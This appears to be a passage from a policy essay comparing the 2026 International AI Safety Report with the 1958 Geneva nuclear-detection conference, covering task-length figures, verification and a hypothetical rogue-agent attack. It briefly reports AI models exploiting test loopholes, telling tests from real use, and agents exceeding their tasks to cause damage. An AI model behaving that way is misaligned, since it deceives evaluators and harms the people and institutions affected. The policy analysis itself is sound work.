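The Report also offers definitions. It uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. The usual Chinese term, *shīkòng*, can also describe a machine that has merely malfunctioned, so an American warning that a system was "out of control" might sound much less serious in Beijing than the speaker intended. The Report includes a glossary, and a footnote points out that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Such notes would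 have helped the scientists in Geneva, because the Russian and English texts of their findings differed on which seismographs to use. The two governments would still have to agree on Chinese wording.

Bengio and colleagues are also more open than the 1958 experts about disagreement among specialists. They report a pilot study on whether AI could soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years to 2024. AI forecasting specialists put the chance at 20 percent, while skilled general forecasters put it at 8 percent. The edition also includes four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. This is much closer to Fisk's suggestion of presenting three networks than to the single network the conference recommended. A government that has seen all four scenarios has less reason to feel deceived if events rule one of them out.

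It is less certain that the International AI Safety Report could respond to a crisis in time. Its two short updates of 2025 came out about six weeks apart, so its writers can work quickly when they have planned to. But they don't seem to have published anything on the incidents of July 2026, when a quick response would have been most useful.

### Whether either side would accept it

A Chinese negotiator could object that people at Western institutions wrote nearly all of the Report. The best reply is that joint authorship did not prevent a dispute over the 1958 findings on detecting nuclear tests. Within five months the American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over new data, and a meeting of their scientists in late 1959 did not settle the disagreement.

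The joint study did at least help start the talks. The reply therefore answers the claim that a jointly written Report would be more accurate or last longer, but it doesn't address a Chinese official's need for a politically safe reason to cite the Report at all. In a crisis, an official who hesitates to cite it could delay the response by several days.

American negotiators would face a different difficulty, because Beijing could ask why it should accept a text that Washington had refused to sign. The Americans could answer that being on the list never meant that a country agreed with the findings. China is on the list, and no serving Chinese official is known to have cited the Report.

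Both sides could also bypass the Report and cite the studies behind it. The Report would then serve only as a reading list, which nobody would have to sign. For instance, its figures for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete come from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models and publishes its methods. Beijing might not consider METR any more neutral than the Report's British secretariat, but Chinese engineers could check METR's work.

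Published research may also be the wrong evidence to rely on in a crisis. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and safeguard most advanced models, and least about those that companies use only internally. Outside researchers with better access can't always publish what they find. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its November 2026 report on whether AI was speeding up AI research at the company. After an attack, the best evidence would probably be in developers' logs and intelligence files.

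But secret evidence makes poor common technical ground, because the other side can't check it. Western scientists, for instance, could learn nothing reliable about Soviet instruments from Fedorov's count of American explosions in 1958. A government could use secret evidence to form its own view, but it would need public evidence to persuade its rival.

The lack of a section on verification is harder to excuse. Negotiators would need to know what a large training run looks like from outside a data centre, and whether an inspector could tell which model the computers were running. The experts of 1958 could at least describe what distant instruments would record from a nuclear explosion, even if they were too confident about the numbers.

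Most of the relevant facts in the 2026 edition are discouraging. Bengio and colleagues write that developers can increasingly spread training across several data centres. Distillation, which copies a stronger model's abilities from its outputs, is also cheap. One round for a DeepSeek model reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the much larger cost of creating the model. Both would probably help a government evade a treaty that relied on watching the biggest data centres, much as Latter's underground cavity would have helped a country evade the seismic network.

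Defenders of the Report can reply that the two governments don't need inspections yet. In September the governments agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents, which they can run without inspecting anything. This is a fair answer for the first weeks of a crisis, but not for an agreement meant to prevent another crisis.

### How fast a finding ages

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably (about 80 percent of the time) complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Later measurements at the same success rate indicate roughly how long such a figure stays useful.

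The measure comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to an AI agent. They fit a curve to the results that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. It can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, h was 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At 80 percent success the same model managed only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same pair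 of figures. Anyone who compared a figure at one success rate with a figure at the other would find a fivefold change in a model that had not changed at all.

Naam gives 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for 1 September 2026. This figure is a reconstruction that converts scores on a broader index of AI capabilities into METR's scale, not a direct measurement by METR. Naam thinks such figures are badly misleading, and compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. The ratios in that comparison imply the last two figures in this table.

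| Source of the figure (all at 80 percent success) | Length of task |
| --- | --- |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 25 to 30 minutes |
| GPT-5's result extended to September 2026 at the growth rate in the 2026 edition | About 1.5 hours |
| Reconstruction given by Naam, September 2026 | 26.7 hours |
| Work inside OpenAI, 2026 | About 12 minutes |
| Work inside Google, 2026 | About 9 minutes |

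On tests like METR's, the half-hour figure was probably far out of date within seven months, since the reconstruction, at 26.7 hours, is more than 50 times higher. Bengio and colleagues had projected that, if the trend continued, agents would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The reconstruction is already more than three working days. The edition gives seven months as the time it takes for task length to double. Even doubling every four months, the pace given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), would have produced only about four hours by September.

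The exact figure of 26.7 hours is not reliable. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the low end, the estimate would be about 12 hours, still more than 20 times the February figure.

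The scale itself is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The progress that Bengio and colleagues reported for 2025, from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, falls almost entirely in the easy range, so it was probably smaller than it looked. The later growth, if the reconstruction is roughly right, is more impressive than it looks.

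For work inside the companies, though, half an hour may have been too generous. Naam finds that the reconstructed figures are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, even when they describe the same models. This may be partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by software, whereas everyday work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

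The edition's warnings have held up better than its numbers. Bengio and colleagues wrote that tests often overstate how useful AI is in practice, and the gap between the benchmark figures and the companies' own data supports this. Similarly, in 1958 the estimated number of earthquakes that the network could not distinguish from a test grew by a factor of 15 to 75 in less than five months, but the experts' point that underground tests were the hardest to identify remained correct. In a crisis, negotiators could use the Report to judge which kinds of evidence to distrust, but they would need to replace nearly every figure on capabilities.

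### An attack of unclear origin

Suppose an AI agent gets into the networks of several hospitals in Ohio and a port in Ningbo in the same week, deleting records and continuing to spread. Parts of its code suggest an American model, but the traffic comes through servers in a third country, and neither government admits to knowing about it. In the language of 1958, both sides have detected an event but cannot identify it.

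| Question in the first weeks | Does the 2026 edition answer it? | What it offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could an AI agent do this without a person directing each step? | Partly | In one competition an agent found 77 percent of the flaws in real software, but the evidence is from before December 2025 |
| Did someone order the attack, or did the agent exceed its task? | Partly | A definition of loss of control and evidence that models exploit loopholes in tests |
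| Which model was it, and who was running it? | No | A warning that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace |
| Can the developer recall the model? | Yes, if it is open-weight | Nobody can recall it |
| If a model passed its safety tests, can investigators rule it out? | Yes | They can't, because tests may miss dangerous abilities |
| What should each government tell the other? | No | The Report does not recommend policy |
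| How can one side check that the other has shut the agent down? | No | There is no section on verification between states |

The two governments would argue first about who was responsible, and a general survey like the report could not settle that. They would need evidence that traced the incident to its source, such as a copy of the model on a seized server or the developer's record of who had used it. Companies would hold much of this evidence, and they are not part of the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up.

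The Report could still save time by ruling out some bad arguments. If Beijing demanded that Washington order the developer to withdraw an open-weight model, an American official could cite the finding that such models cannot be withdrawn, which China Daily has already repeated. If Washington insisted that an American model could not be responsible because it had passed the government's tests, a Chinese official could cite the evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. In each case a government would have to accept a finding that helped the other side, but the finding would be narrow and easy to check.

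Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, and this statement could do harm in a crisis. A hurried official might conclude from it that a person must have ordered the attack, and suspect the rival government. That doesn't follow, because agents can do damage without escaping human control for good, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A finding that was reassuring when it came out could, a year later, lead the two governments to blame each other, so the writers have good reason to revise such statements before numbers that are merely out of date.

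### Proposals for a more useful assessment

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment proposed that the UN produce broad assessments with governments closely involved, while a separate group led by independent scientists continued a narrower yearly study of advanced AI. The current arrangement is fairly close to this, with Bengio leading one assessment and co-chairing the other. It reduces duplication, but Washington has kept its distance from both assessments.

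Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted governments to have more say over the text. A council of 40 states would approve the yearly assessment and could change its wording by a two-thirds vote, and any member could add a dissenting footnote. They recommended that the council normally include the leading AI countries, because leaving them out would badly damage its credibility.

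The two-thirds voting rule would suit the UN better than a crisis between two countries. The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel over American objections, so the rule could easily produce a text that most countries accepted and the United States did not. In talks between Washington and Beijing, the agreement of those two governments would matter more than that of the other 38 council members.

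Morse and colleagues' proposal on timing is more useful here. Groups of specialists would publish updates every six months, along with special reports on urgent topics, which could come out as preliminary drafts before the main committee had finished with them. After an attack, a short draft on how to trace an AI agent would help more than a yearly survey. The Report could adopt this practice without a UN vote.

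The proposal that deals most directly with verification is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Bengio is one of the co-authors, and so are at least four other people who worked on the 2026 edition. They ask what a government would risk by working with a rival on AI safety, and look for four dangers:

- The work might make AI systems in general more capable.
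- It might help the rival catch up.
- It might expose sensitive information.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that research on verification and on shared protocols carries less risk than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. A method for confirming how much computing power went into a training run, for instance, would not make anyone's models better. Developing it could still expose secrets about chips or a data centre's security, and a partner might build in a flaw that let it fake compliance later. They suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a rival could use the same computers and software to build stronger models, and joint evaluations of weapons abilities can involve secrets about the weapons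 themselves.

The ranking is sensible, though every author works at a Western institution, so their view of what Beijing would consider risky is partly guesswork. The ranking also suggests a problem with the plans for the 2026 talks, where Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Exchanging general methods would be fairly safe, since it is close to a shared protocol, but comparing tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons would soon lead them to material that neither wants to reveal.

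Bucknall and colleagues also draw on Cold War precedents, but they begin with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 instead of the 1958 conference. American and Soviet specialists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This is probably the better model for AI because the specialists tested their instruments together on real explosions and could see whether they worked, while the 1958 experts had to estimate how a monitoring network would perform before anyone had built it. Two governments could do something similar on a small scale by asking specialists from both countries to trace a harmless AI agent through a test network.

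Bucknall and colleagues also cite a case that needed no joint work. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Methods for containing AI agents during tests might be shared in the same way today, if a company could describe them without showing an attacker how to get around them.

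The joint working group that American officials wanted in 2026 could take on some of this. The experience of 1958 suggests giving it one narrow question, asking for several options with the limits of each, and agreeing in advance on how to revise the answer when new data arrive. It should also have someone in each capital who can say how much risk is acceptable, which Fisk never had. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules on what information to share and with whom. That would be a good first task, because the two governments have agreed to report incidents to each other but have not said publicly what counts as one.
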